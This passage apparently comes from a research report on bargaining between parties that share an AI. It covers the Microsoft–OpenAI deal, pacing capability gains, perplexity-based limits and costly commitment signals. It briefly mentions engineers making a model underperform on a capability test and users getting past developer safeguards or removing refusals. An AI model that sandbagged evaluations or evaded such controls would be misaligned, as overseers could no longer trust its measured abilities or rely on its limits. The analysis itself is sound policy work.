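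A firm can win the learning race and still stay in the venture. In 1984, for example, General Motors and Toyota reopened a General Motors plant in Fremont, California, as a joint venture. General Motors wanted to learn Toyota's way of making cars, and Toyota wanted to learn how to work with American employees and suppliers. Toyota opened its own plant in Kentucky in 1988, while General Motors took much longer to spread what it had learned. Yet Toyota stayed in the venture until General Motors withdrew during its bankruptcy in 2009.

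The work of Hennart and colleagues is stronger evidence about how often partners learn and leave than Hamel's nine cases, because it covers whole groups of firms rather than a few that a researcher chose to study closely. It does not refute the mechanism, because firms that feared exploitation may have stayed out of joint ventures or protected themselves when they signed, leaving few partners with both the wish and the opportunity to exploit anyone. Still, given this evidence, a principal should not assume its partner will leave merely because the partner is learning quickly.

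### How firms protect themselves

A firm can limit what its partner sees by supplying a finished component while keeping the production method to itself, or by sending all requests for information through one person. This slows the partner's learning, but it also reduces what the two can invent together. With a shared AI, D might let R use the model through an interface without giving R the trained model.

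Partners can also agree on how one will buy out the other. Under a common arrangement, either partner may name a price for a half share, and the other must then buy the first partner's half or sell its own at that price. This favours the faster learner, even though both partners have the same rights. Suppose A could run the venture alone and make it worth 10, while B still lacks A's skill and could make it worth only 6. B will sell its half for anything above 3, so A can offer slightly more than 3 and keep almost 7. If they had fixed the price at 5 when they signed, B would have received almost 2 more. A principal that fears it will learn slowly should agree on the exit price early or leave it to an outside valuer.

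Staged transfer addresses the failed bargain between A and B. B could pay a little over 3 for the first year of teaching and a little over 1.2 for the second, releasing the money as A does the work, instead of paying 5 at once. A would then have a reason to continue in each year, and neither would risk more than one instalment. The method works only if B can tell whether A is teaching, which is harder with research methods than with machines.

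Finally, one partner can own part of the other. If A owned a quarter of B, it would receive a quarter of whatever it helped B earn, so it would have less reason to stop teaching B and less to gain from terms that favored A at B's expense. The stake would also protect A, because A would profit from it even if B became the stronger firm.

### Microsoft and OpenAI

The partnership between Microsoft and OpenAI has used nearly all of these safeguards. The two companies divide money, access and legal rights, but their published terms don't give either company a weight in the objective of OpenAI's models. Calling the partnership a learning race is an interpretation of those terms and of the companies' later actions.

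SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026) dates the partnership to 2019, when Microsoft invested $1 billion. Microsoft later became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. OpenAI needed money and enormous computing power, and Microsoft needed models for its products. By the end of its 2026 financial year, Microsoft had paid $11.9 billion of the $13 billion it has committed, according to CentrumXP's *Microsoft po raz pierwszy wyjawił, ile zarobił na współpracy z OpenAI*.

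The early terms between OpenAI and Microsoft made a sudden shift in power possible. According to OpenAI's description of its own structure, its board would decide when the company had built AGI, and Microsoft's licence would not cover it. OpenAI could therefore cut Microsoft off from the most valuable product of their work by judging that it had built AGI, a vague term. As AGI seemed to get closer, Microsoft had more reason to prepare for losing access, and OpenAI had more reason to bring up the clause in renegotiations.

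The companies changed the terms in October 2025 and again in April 2026. The first change came when OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Microsoft (2025) published the October terms, and Microsoft (2026) and OpenAI (2026) published the April terms in identical words. Azure, in the table, is Microsoft's cloud service.

| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
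|---|---|---|
| Declaring AGI | An independent expert panel must verify OpenAI's declaration | No mention |
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Until 2032, including models built after AGI | Until 2032, but no longer exclusive |
| Share of OpenAI's revenue paid to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Until 2030, whatever OpenAI's technology achieves, with a cap on the total |
| Where OpenAI may sell | Access for outside developers only through Azure until AGI | Any cloud, though products normally appear on Azure first |

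Under the October agreement, OpenAI could no longer end Microsoft's rights on its own. The agreement also set limits on learning. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft could now pursue AGI alone or with others, but if it used OpenAI's intellectual property to do so before anyone had declared AGI, its models would be subject to limits on computing power. Those limits were far above the size of the systems used to train the leading models of the time, so they mainly restrained Microsoft as a future rival.

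In return, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's computing contracts. OpenAI also agreed to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services. The exchange was sensible in the model's terms because Microsoft lost some control over OpenAI's choice of suppliers but received a large, enforceable claim on its future spending.

The April change made the payments between the companies depend less on AGI. Under the October terms, Microsoft would have lost its revenue share once the panel verified AGI, so the companies would have wanted opposite verdicts. A fixed end date removes that conflict, and the cap limits what OpenAI has to pay if it grows faster than either company expected. If the principals of a shared AI tie their shares to a milestone that nobody can define precisely, they will fight over the definition. Dates are easier to apply, but their drawback is that everyone knows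 when the protection will run out. As 2032 approaches, Microsoft's position will depend more on what it can build without OpenAI.

Microsoft has been preparing for that. *Microsoft swaps in its own AI over OpenAI in some apps* (Stan, 2026) reported in July that the company had started to use its own models for some features. In October, its AI chief told staff that Microsoft had trained a better model than OpenAI's with a quarter of the computing power, according to *Microsoft's AI Chief Says It Built a Better Model Than OpenAI's* (Ehsan, 2026). Microsoft has also told investors that it is "innovating on OpenAI IP" to evaluate its products and reduce their costs. It also has a stake in Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor, and reported a $3.2 billion gain on that investment in one quarter (Microsoft, 2026).

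These facts fit the idea of relative scope. Microsoft can use what it learns in office software, search, programming tools and cloud services, so its private benefits could be large. The facts do not show that Microsoft learned from OpenAI how to build its own models, because it could have hired the people and bought the chips without the partnership.

OpenAI also reduced its dependence on Microsoft. It already had cloud deals with Amazon and Google before the April amendment (Foley 2026, *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*). In June 2026 it said it had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, and CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* put its value at $852 billion. Raising money from the public would reduce its need for Microsoft's funding.

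So both disagreement points improved. That differs from the case of R and D, in which one side's gain was the other's loss, and it probably made new terms easier to reach. The two companies were also earning more together than before, so staying became more valuable even as each became better able to leave. CentrumXP reports that Microsoft took in $24.1 billion from its agreements with OpenAI during its 2026 financial year, or about $6 billion a quarter. 24matins' *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois* (2026) put the figure for a single quarter at $10 billion, nearly 11% of Microsoft's revenue.

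Microsoft's shares in OpenAI help to stabilize the arrangement by offsetting part of what Microsoft would lose if new terms favored OpenAI. Microsoft held roughly 27% after the October restructuring, a stake then worth about $135 billion. If OpenAI were valued at $852 billion, a 27% stake would be worth about $230 billion. If new terms moved $10 billion from Microsoft to OpenAI, Microsoft would in effect get $2.7 billion back as a shareholder. OpenAI lacks the same protection because the published terms give it no matching stake in Microsoft.

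SiliconANGLE counted at least three revisions to the deal between the start of 2025 and April 2026. The learning-race theory correctly suggests that the partners would keep reopening the deal as their need for each other changed. It explains less well why they settled each time. Rapid growth, mutual stakes and the prospect of expensive lawsuits could all have contributed, but one partnership that is still running is not enough evidence to tell which mattered most.

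### What contracts and courts supply

Courts help mainly because they let a company make a believable promise about next year. In the running example, D would accept peace if it received all of this year's output and half of every later year's, but R would later leave it only 0.45 a year. Suppose they sign a contract giving D 0.52 a year, and a court is 80% likely to make R pay full compensation if it breaks the contract. If R cut D to 0.45, D would lose 0.07 a year, worth 0.7 in total, and could expect to recover 0.56 of that. D's future would be worth 4.5 + 0.56 = 5.06, slightly more than the 5 it needs.

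The court does not have to be perfect, because the parties can make up for some doubt about enforcement by promising D more. R might still break the contract, since it would expect to pay a little less than it had taken. But D would lose too little to want a conflict now. (The example leaves out lawyers' fees and delay, both of which would make D ask for more.)

Company law also lets a firm own a stake in its partner's future. Microsoft can own 27% of OpenAI because a register records who owns the shares and a court will uphold that record. Governments cannot buy shares in a rival state. They could own shares in a common AI company, as in Bostrom's plan, but the state that hosted the company could change the law that protected their shares.

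Public companies must also disclose a good deal. Investors learned what OpenAI pays Microsoft because American securities law requires Microsoft to publish audited accounts, and its executives can face penalties for misleading statements. No comparable authority could make a government publish accurate accounts of a secret AI programme. Even for companies, disclosure has limits. Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report to the regulator, describes its research and product development as "not materially dependent on any single license". An outsider can learn little from this general statement about how well Microsoft could manage without OpenAI.

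Courts are least useful for controlling what a partner learns. Microsoft's report describes how the company works to enforce its patents, copyrights and trade secrets in many countries, and a judge can stop a firm from using a stolen secret. But a partner that learns something with permission hasn't stolen it, and a judge cannot make its engineers forget it. California, where OpenAI is based, also generally refuses to enforce contracts that forbid employees to join a competitor. Firms must therefore decide before they start what each may do with the knowledge it gains, as Microsoft and OpenAI did with their limits on computing power.

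States could write the same clauses into a treaty. They could appoint a panel of experts to rule on whether AGI had arrived, fix the dates on which rights expired and release their contributions in stages. But if the stronger state ignored the panel, no court could seize its data centres or collect damages from its treasury. Staged contributions would keep more of their value than the other clauses, because a state can stop its next delivery without anyone else's help.

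## Slowing and spacing out gains in capability

Principals can phase in the AI's improvements as well as their own contributions, so that R gains strength over several years instead of all at once. R then has more years to compensate D, and D can still defend its claim while most of the compensation arrives. Enough extra time can make peace possible where a single jump would rule it out. The time needed depends on D's total decline in strength, and principals who check each step separately will underestimate it.

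### How many steps a decline needs

In the running example, D would win a conflict now with probability 0.6, each side would lose 0.5 by fighting, and δ is 0.9. Suppose R's gains will lower D's chance by 0.3 in total, and let Δ_k be the fall after k years. If peace lasts for k years, D can receive at most the whole output of those years. After that, R can threaten to fight, so D can get only what R's threat leaves. Conflict is therefore unavoidable if, for some k,

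p/(1−δ) − c_D > (1−δ^k)/(1−δ) + δ^k[(p−Δ_k)/(1−δ) + c_R].

With k = 1, this is the earlier single-year condition. The left side is D's expected payoff from fighting now, which is 5.5. The table gives the right side after the full fall of 0.3.

| How the fall arrives | All output until then | Most D can get afterwards, valued today | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step of 0.30 | 1.00 | 3.15 | 4.15 |
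| Two steps of 0.15 | 1.90 | 2.84 | 4.74 |
| Three steps of 0.10 | 2.71 | 2.55 | 5.26 |
| Four steps of 0.075 | 3.44 | 2.30 | 5.74 |

The condition limits the total fall to 0.15 after one year, 0.21 after two, 0.27 after three and 0.34 after four. Three yearly steps of 0.10 fail because they total 0.30 by the third year. D would tolerate any one of them alone, since a single fall rules out peace only if it exceeds 0.15. Four yearly steps of 0.075 also total 0.30, but they stay within the limit every year.

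Under the four-step plan, R can keep only about 7% of the output during the first four years, even if it later gives D the best terms R could accept. If R makes all the offers, the earlier limit of 0.05 applies to each step, and the same decline would need six years. Greater patience also lengthens the schedule. With δ = 0.95, a decline in equal steps needs ten years instead of four to pass the same test.

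### Slow declines and delayed conflicts

The political scientist Colin Krainin showed that slow but persistent shifts in power can cause war, perhaps after a delay. The many-year condition explains why. If D's chance of winning falls by 0.08 a year, the condition never rules out peace, however long the decline lasts. If it falls by 0.09 a year, the condition rules out peace when the decline lasts three years, but not when it lasts two. D would attack at the start of the three-year decline, while it was strongest, and an observer who noticed only the first year's loss would think D had overreacted.

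Postponing a large gain without spreading it out only delays conflict. Suppose the principals agree to hold back an upgrade for three years, after which R gains the full 0.3 within a year. D has no reason to fight at first, because its chance of winning stays at 0.6 and each year of waiting postpones the damage a conflict would do. In the fourth year, however, D faces the whole drop in its chance of winning at once, and it fights. To prevent the conflict altogether, the principals would have had to use the three years to change what came next, for instance by moving chips to D.

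D also has to believe that R will follow the schedule to its end. Suppose R keeps to the four-step plan for two years and then takes the last two steps together. D's chance is 0.45 by then, and it would tolerate a fall of up to 0.17, so it would accept the combined fall of 0.15 without fighting. But D can foresee this at the start. It would reject the plan before the first step, because the decline would take three years instead of four and peace would be worth at most 5.26. Limits built into the hardware might make R's promise more believable.

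### How fast AI is improving

The evaluation organisation METR tracks AI progress by time horizon. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which an AI agent should succeed half the time. Most of the tasks are in software. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimated in November that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, a tenfold increase in a year. From 2019 to 2025 they had doubled about every seven months, roughly tripling each year.

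METR's estimate of how fast AI time horizons are growing is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take over each task. The estimated doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizon estimates could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times contain a systematic error as large as the differences between people.

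None of this measures Δ, because a better model that helped R and D equally might not change their odds in a conflict at all. But faster progress does make any head start more valuable. At the current rate, a six-month lead means a time horizon 3.2 times as long, up from 1.8 times at the earlier rate.

The speed of progress within a single company also affects how long a schedule would last. METR had access to internal data at Anthropic. Its central finding, as reported in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), was that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's contribution to the research probably accounts for most of the acceleration. A deal can survive a decline in D of 0.3 over four years, but not over two. If D's decline kept pace with capability, doubling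 the speed of progress would shorten the four years to two.

Meeting more often does not solve this problem. If D's chance of winning falls in twelve monthly steps of 0.025 instead of one yearly step of 0.3, D still receives only one year's output before that chance reaches 0.3, so peace is still worth at most 4.15 to D. Frequent meetings help the principals notice a change and adjust the terms, but they give R no more time to compensate D.

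### Tools for setting the pace

A cap on compute limits the chips or arithmetic operations used in training. Inspectors can count chips and measure electricity, which makes this the easiest limit to check from outside, but R could rent chips abroad or split one large training run into several that look unrelated. A greater weakness is that algorithms keep improving, so a fixed amount of compute trains a stronger model each year. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities. The cap would have to fall over time to hold capability steady, and the engineers best able to judge how fast it should fall may work for R.

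Principals could instead cap capability directly, for example by refusing to train a model with a time horizon above 24 hours. Given the possible error in measuring how long the tasks take humans, a model that scored 24 hours might really be at 10 or 55 hours, an error of about four months either way at the current rate of progress. R's engineers could also make the model do badly on the test. And R could keep using the model under a cap, so if R has more factories, its advantage may grow for as long as the cap lasts.

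Staged release allows training to continue but fixes the dates on which the principals may start to use each new version. D can easily see when a version comes out, but if R hosts the system, D will find it much harder to tell whether R has been using the next version in private for months. If an outsider races ahead, the principals can respond faster than they could under a cap on training, because the stronger model already exists. But releasing it early would shift power in one large step, which the schedule was meant to prevent.

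Under simultaneous access, every principal gets a new version on the same day and with the same working time. The system's logs can record who used it and for how long, though the host may control the logs and could give its own requests priority. A secret head start of one month now gives about a 21% longer time horizon. Simultaneous access doesn't reduce R's greater ability to use what the AI produces, but it doesn't slow the project either, so the principals could keep it even while an outsider was catching up.

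A review before each upgrade could estimate how much D's position would worsen. The reviewers should count the total fall since the agreement began, because three upgrades that each lowered D's chance by 0.10 would all pass if judged separately. Both principals have reasons to cheat. R may hide test results that show how much it would gain, and D may invent safety concerns to delay an upgrade that favours R. A deadline after which the upgrade goes ahead by default would limit D's delays, but R could then withhold information until the deadline passed. If an outsider were ahead, there would be strong pressure to shorten every review.

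Compensating D at each step makes a slow schedule acceptable, but does not itself slow R. Suppose R makes all the offers and D's chance falls by 0.05 a year for six years. R can keep the peace by giving D all of the output in the first year, 95% in the second, and so on down to 75% in the sixth, followed by 25% a year for ever. Each of the first six payments includes 0.45 of a year's output as compensation for the next step, and D receives it before the step takes place. D has to rely on the schedule being kept, but never on R's generosity, because from the seventh year it receives only what its remaining strength would secure anyway. Payments are easy to count, but the principals could disagree indefinitely about how far an upgrade had lowered D's odds, so a fixed payment for each upgrade may be more practical. If an outsider races ahead, R will want to spend the money on training instead.

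### Inspection that reveals too much

All of these tools require a way to check what the principals are doing. Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this need is the main reason states seldom agree to limit their weapons. Inspectors must see enough to be sure that a state is complying, but not so much that they threaten its security. The Belfer Center's *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control* explains that what inspectors learn while checking an agreement can also reveal other capabilities or targets. If no level of access is both informative enough and safe enough, the states keep arming, even though both would prefer a deal.

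The earlier example of secret training can show how large the window is. D struck on suspicion 80% of the time, so even an honest R expected to lose 0.8. Inspections that caught two-thirds of secret runs instead of half would end these attacks, so R should accept the inspections as long as it lost less than 0.8 from the exposure. D was losing 0.5 because of its own suspicion, and could offer R up to that amount to accept more exposure. But R might still refuse if inspectors would also learn how to copy its training methods or where a saboteur could do the most damage.

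In Coe and Vaynman's main model, only one side can arm. They find in their online appendix that the main results also hold when both sides can. That case is closer to the position of R and D, since either could train a rival model in secret.

AI developers already face a version of this problem. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to protect confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its broad conclusions about risk. A principal in D's position would similarly have to choose between trusting the inspectors' verdict and demanding evidence that would help it catch up.

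Inspectors who work for neither principal would widen the window, because they could see everything and report only whether R had kept to the schedule. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposed that every leading AI company give such evaluators continuous, employee-like access, and compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to doing this without waiting for other companies, and by November it had begun working with embedded evaluators.

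Coe and Vaynman's argument is probably weaker inside a shared project, where D's engineers already know the system well, but it applies in full to whatever each principal does outside the project. For example, D might let R see every log of the shared AI and still refuse to let R's inspectors into the data centre where D is building a rival AI.

### The 2026 proposals for capability limits

In the autumn of 2026, leaders of AI companies began to propose shared limits on the pace of AI for safety reasons. Amodei's essay called on companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law prevented such agreements. On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed evolving limits on how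 far the most capable AI may exceed people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improve.

According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, OpenAI wants common rules so that cautious companies do not fall behind, and says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". The proposal does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismissed it as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is harsh on a first proposal, but the proposal does not yet set a limit that a company could break.

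The suggested measure is perplexity. A language model reads text in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word, and gives a probability to every token that might come next. Perplexity is low when the model gave high probabilities to the tokens that actually came next. A model that gave each correct token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which is 0.69 in this example. They measure it after pretraining, the stage in which the model learns to predict a huge collection of text.

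OpenAI tests its models on some of its own code that it keeps out of training. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, meaning it typically gave the correct token a probability of 37%, and that models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76, or 47%. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), acknowledged that publishing these scores would show competitors where the company stood, but thought shared safety measures were more urgent. He expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. Under the proposed agreement, developers would stop at a first limit until people's ability to monitor AI reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning.

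A limit of this kind could arrive soon. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since. A fall from 0.76 to 0.69 would take more than three years at the old rate but takes about five months at the new one.

Kaplan published Anthropic's curve on 4 December and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but raised three objections to a limit based on loss. One was that loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model receives rewards for good answers. Kaplan compared several models' losses with their scores on an index of general capability that Anthropic uses.

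| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but very different abilities, and GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but is less capable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. A limit on loss would hardly have restrained OpenAI over that time, even though its models improved enormously.

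Kaplan also objects that developers can change the measured loss by organising training or formatting the test differently. A final objection is that a cap on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Kaplan would rather combine several measures, including overall capability, a model's ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

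Companies are also hard to compare because each measures loss on its own code. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, explains that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens than OpenAI's do. If two models predict a passage equally well but one splits it into 130 tokens and the other into 160, the second model's loss per token is 19% lower. That model would seem closer to a common limit without being more capable.

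Kaplan's objections make a convincing case against using loss as the only measure, but it still has some value as one of several. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov studied models whose trained parameters are public and estimated that capability at a fixed perplexity still rises about 52% as fast as at the frontier, with a range of 35% to 75%. On that estimate, a cap on perplexity could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that the figure applies reliably to the leading companies, especially once a cap makes every other method of improvement more attractive.

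### Whether safety limits would steady a bargain

A slower pace could help R and D reach a deal, although none of these proposals is about dividing an AI's objective between principals. If D's chance of winning would otherwise fall by 0.3 in two years, a cap that slowed the decline to 52% of that speed would stretch it to almost four years, which is long enough for a deal. At 75%, the decline would take two years and eight months, which is too short. Both figures are within the estimate's uncertainty, so the cap may or may not slow the decline enough. It is also uncertain whether capability and power move together.

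The design of the limits matters at least as much as their average effect. Pachocki's first limit would last until a milestone in monitoring, and nobody knows when that will come. Meanwhile, R could collect chips and prepare the next training run, so capability might jump to the next limit within months of the milestone. Even if people had the new model safely under control, D would face the same postponed jump that ends the moratorium in the earlier example. To keep a bargain stable, successive limits would need to be close together, with a minimum time between them. Spacing the limits by a fixed distance in loss cannot guarantee that minimum time, because at the rates Cotra and colleagues report, a step of 0.02 lasts 11 months at the old pace and about seven weeks at the new one.

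Ceilings and speed limits also affect rivals differently. If R and D run separate projects and R reaches a ceiling first, D can catch up while R waits. A speed limit that lets both improve at the same rate preserves R's lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei asks legislators for speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and for broader pacing. When Amodei first called for pacing in September, Karpf objected in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that the call came from the head of the company winning the race. A leader may be sincere about safety and still prefer rules that keep it ahead, so D should look at which kind of limit R proposes.

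Perplexity would work better inside a shared project than between companies. Successive versions of a single AI divide text into tokens the same way, so the principals could compare them directly. Each principal could also keep its own test text secret, which would make it harder for R's engineers to train the model on it. But the test would still miss gains from reinforcement learning, and it could not measure a model that R had trained elsewhere.

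The milestone could itself cause conflict. If passing the next limit favours R, R will want the monitors to declare success and D will want them to find another problem. OpenAI and Microsoft had the same difficulty when payments depended on a declaration of AGI. An independent panel would help, but it would need to judge safety without considering who gains, and the principals would need to deal with those gains through compensation agreed beforehand.

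Competition from outsiders limits how much R and D can gain by slowing down. Amodei rejects a complete halt partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, and he wants the United States to seek an understanding with China while keeping its restrictions on chip exports. In the running example, conflict between R and D would waste a tenth of the AI's total value. If slowing down lost them more than that to a third developer, their combined payoff would be higher if they fought over a fast project than if they shared a slow one. They could avoid both losses by keeping the project fast and moving enough chips to D to slow the shift in power.

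## How a rising party can bind itself

If R is unwilling to give D more chips, or a rival outside the project is advancing too fast to allow it, R can try to keep its strength and convince D that it will not use it against D. Most work on this problem concerns states. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest ask how the United States could persuade its rivals that it would respect their sovereignty even if AI gave it a decisive strategic advantage. They do not discuss principals who share an AI, so the applications to R and D below go beyond their paper.

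### Why a promise may not last

R still faces the usual commitment problem, which Patell and Guest call the power shift problem. A fine that looks ruinous today may be trivial to a party that AI has made ten times richer. R's good behaviour today is weak evidence of how it will behave later, because its partners can still hurt it now.

The people in charge may also change, which Patell and Guest call the type shift problem. A party's type is how much its decision-makers would want to exploit dominance. New leaders can replace the ones who made the promise, and the old ones can change their minds as dominance comes within reach. Nobody has held so much power before, so D has no record from which to predict how either group would behave.

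### Four kinds of costly signal

An aggressive rising party would offer the same reassurances as a restrained one, so a rising party has to back its words with a costly signal. Patell and Guest use Kai Quek's division of such signals into four kinds, which differ in when the party bears the cost and whether the cost depends on its later behaviour.

| Signal | Example | When R pays | Can it stop an aggressive R? |
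|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | A public promise | Later, and only if R breaks the promise | Yes, if the penalty is large enough |
| Sunk cost | Research spending on making AI obey the promise | Now, whatever R does later | No |
| Installment cost | Yearly upkeep of a military base that protects an ally | Later, whatever R does | No |
| Reducible cost | A deposit that R gets back for good behaviour | Now, with a refund if R keeps the promise | Yes, if the deposit is large enough |

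Patell and Guest support these answers with a short game. R is either restrained or aggressive, and D cannot tell which. R first accepts a penalty m, which it incurs only if it later exploits its dominance. D sees m and decides whether to attack, which would make each side lose c. If D does not attack, R becomes dominant and chooses whether to exploit its position. If an aggressive R does so, it gains V − m and D loses L, which is more than c. (The paper writes V_D for V and V_B for L.) A restrained R gains nothing from exploitation. If R does not exploit its position, both sides get 0.

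The last move determines the rest. An aggressive R gets V − m from exploiting its dominance and 0 from refraining, so it refrains if

m ≥ V.

If the penalty is at least V, D can infer that R won't exploit it. D then expects 0 from peace and −c from attacking, so it doesn't attack. R has good reason to accept the penalty, because accepting avoids a war and R will never incur it. If the penalty is smaller than V, an aggressive R would accept it, wait until it was dominant and exploit D anyway.

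A large enough penalty therefore works even though D never learns R's type. An aggressive R accepts the penalty too, because D would attack if it refused. The two types would act differently only if an aggressive R also lost something by leaving its dominance unused, perhaps because it feared that D would catch up. If that loss were at least c and the penalty were at least V + c, an aggressive R would rather face an attack immediately than accept the penalty.

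Sunk costs fail to show that R is restrained, because an aggressive R has more to gain from a few years of peace. Suppose an attack would cost each side 0.5, and R could take D's whole share of 0.6 a year. At a discount factor of 0.9, V and L are then both 6. A restrained R would spend up to 0.5 to prevent the attack. An aggressive R would spend up to 6.5, because peace also gives it the chance to gain 6. It would therefore pay any sum that a restrained R would. If D saw R spend 3, it should be more worried, since only an aggressive R would spend that much. Installment costs fail for the same reason.

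Fearon's older work on signals gave a more hopeful result for threats. A state that mobilises its army takes on a burden that a bluffing state might not accept, because the bluffing state does not want to fight. But a party that expects to become dominant has little to fear from a fight once it is, so it does not have that reason to stop pretending.

A deposit works under the same condition as a penalty, m ≥ V, but D does not have to rely on anyone's willingness to punish R. In the game, R also loses the deposit if D attacks. A real agreement should not give the deposit to D in that case, or D would have a reason to attack.

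### How large the penalty must be

The usual penalty for breaking a promise is a damaged reputation, which is probably too small a penalty to deter a rising party here. American voters might not punish a president for deceiving an adversary, particularly if the United States benefited. Other governments can punish a state in their later dealings with it, but a dominant state may no longer need those dealings. Patell and Guest still expect some penalty, because a state that ruled by force would give up the admiration it could have earned by outgrowing its rivals peacefully.

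Laws can make a promise harder to break if their drafters foresee how a government would use AI. Congress could demand a say before any first strike, for example. But a 2014 bill on war powers covered only combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. An attack with AI-built weapons might involve no soldiers and end much sooner. Such reforms could also alarm rivals, who might conclude that the United States was about to acquire these weapons.

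R's gain from breaking a deal over a shared AI depends on how much R could take. Cutting D's share from 0.6 to 0.45 would be worth 1.5 to R, and taking all of it would be worth 6. If the AI's output grew tenfold, these gains would rise to 15 and 60, and a penalty fixed at signing would no longer deter R, so the penalty should grow with output.

A change of leaders could also make a restrained R aggressive before it is dominant. If the chance of this is p, D expects to lose pL by waiting, so it holds back only if p ≤ c/L. In the example that limit is 0.5/6, or about 8%. If the chance is 2% a year, D can trust R's good character for four years but not for five. In Patell and Guest's game, a penalty of at least V restrains an aggressive leader whether that leader arrives late or was there at the start, although they present the change of leaders as a weakness of tying hands. The change matters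 only if the new leader could value dominance at more than m.

Uncertainty makes R's task easier. D may doubt that dominance is possible, that R will achieve it, or that R would exploit it. If D gives each an even chance, the combined probability is 12.5%, which is above the 8% threshold, so D would attack. R could prevent the attack by lowering the last probability from a half to just under a third. Several weak measures together might achieve that, such as regular diplomatic contact and appointing officials with a record of restraint.

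### Taking the option away

R could also make exploitation impossible or make the penalty automatic. Patell and Guest consider several ways to do this and regard most of them as speculative. They think the United States would be very unlikely to accept the most drastic ones today.

A model specification is a document that sets out how a developer wants its AI to behave. R could write a commitment to respect D's sovereignty into this document and train the AI to refuse any request that would violate it. In a shared project, the clause might forbid the AI to help one principal remove another's rights. D can read the document, but it also has to check that the training worked, that R has not altered the model since, and that R has no other powerful model. Users often get AI systems to do things their developers tried to prevent, and anyone with a copy of the trained model can remove its refusals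 cheaply. In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, Delaney still considers an AI that is unwilling to disempower other nations a promising remedy, along with better lie detectors for leaders who sign treaties. A lie detector would test only a leader's present intentions, so it would not protect D against a change of leaders.

Hardware limits would keep certain abilities out of the AI altogether. Researchers have proposed attaching devices to AI chips to enforce agreed rules on what the chips may do. D could inspect the devices for signs of tampering, though they may take several years to develop. General research ability is a harder problem because it is enough to design weapons. An AI that knew nothing about missiles might still help R's engineers with materials and guidance, and banning all such help would also block much useful science.

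Under escrow, an independent third party holds something valuable and returns it only if R keeps its promise. Money is a poor choice, because R could wait for the refund and then break the promise. Patell and Guest prefer AI chips. R would keep many of its chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely for as long as it kept its promise. If R broke the promise, the host could seize or destroy them. D can check this arrangement more easily than any promise about software, because its inspectors can count the chips. The arrangement fails if R builds enough capacity at home to do without the foreign chips, or if it takes them back by force. To take them back, R would have to attack the host and D at the same time, because the host could destroy the chips as soon as it saw D under attack. D also depends on the host being willing to act against R, as it would with any outside guarantee.

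Some weapons might work only in defence, like the "active shields" that the engineer Eric Drexler described in 1987. A lock would let each weapon fire only after its sensors detected an attack, so R could not use it to strike first. D would have to confirm that each weapon contained the lock, that R had few weapons without one, and that R was not building replacements. R might try to fool the sensors by faking an attack to unlock its weapons, and D might hide a real attack to keep them locked. Each side would also press for trigger conditions that it secretly knew how to fake. A simpler lock, which disables a missile when it enters D's airspace, would only need to detect the missile's location.

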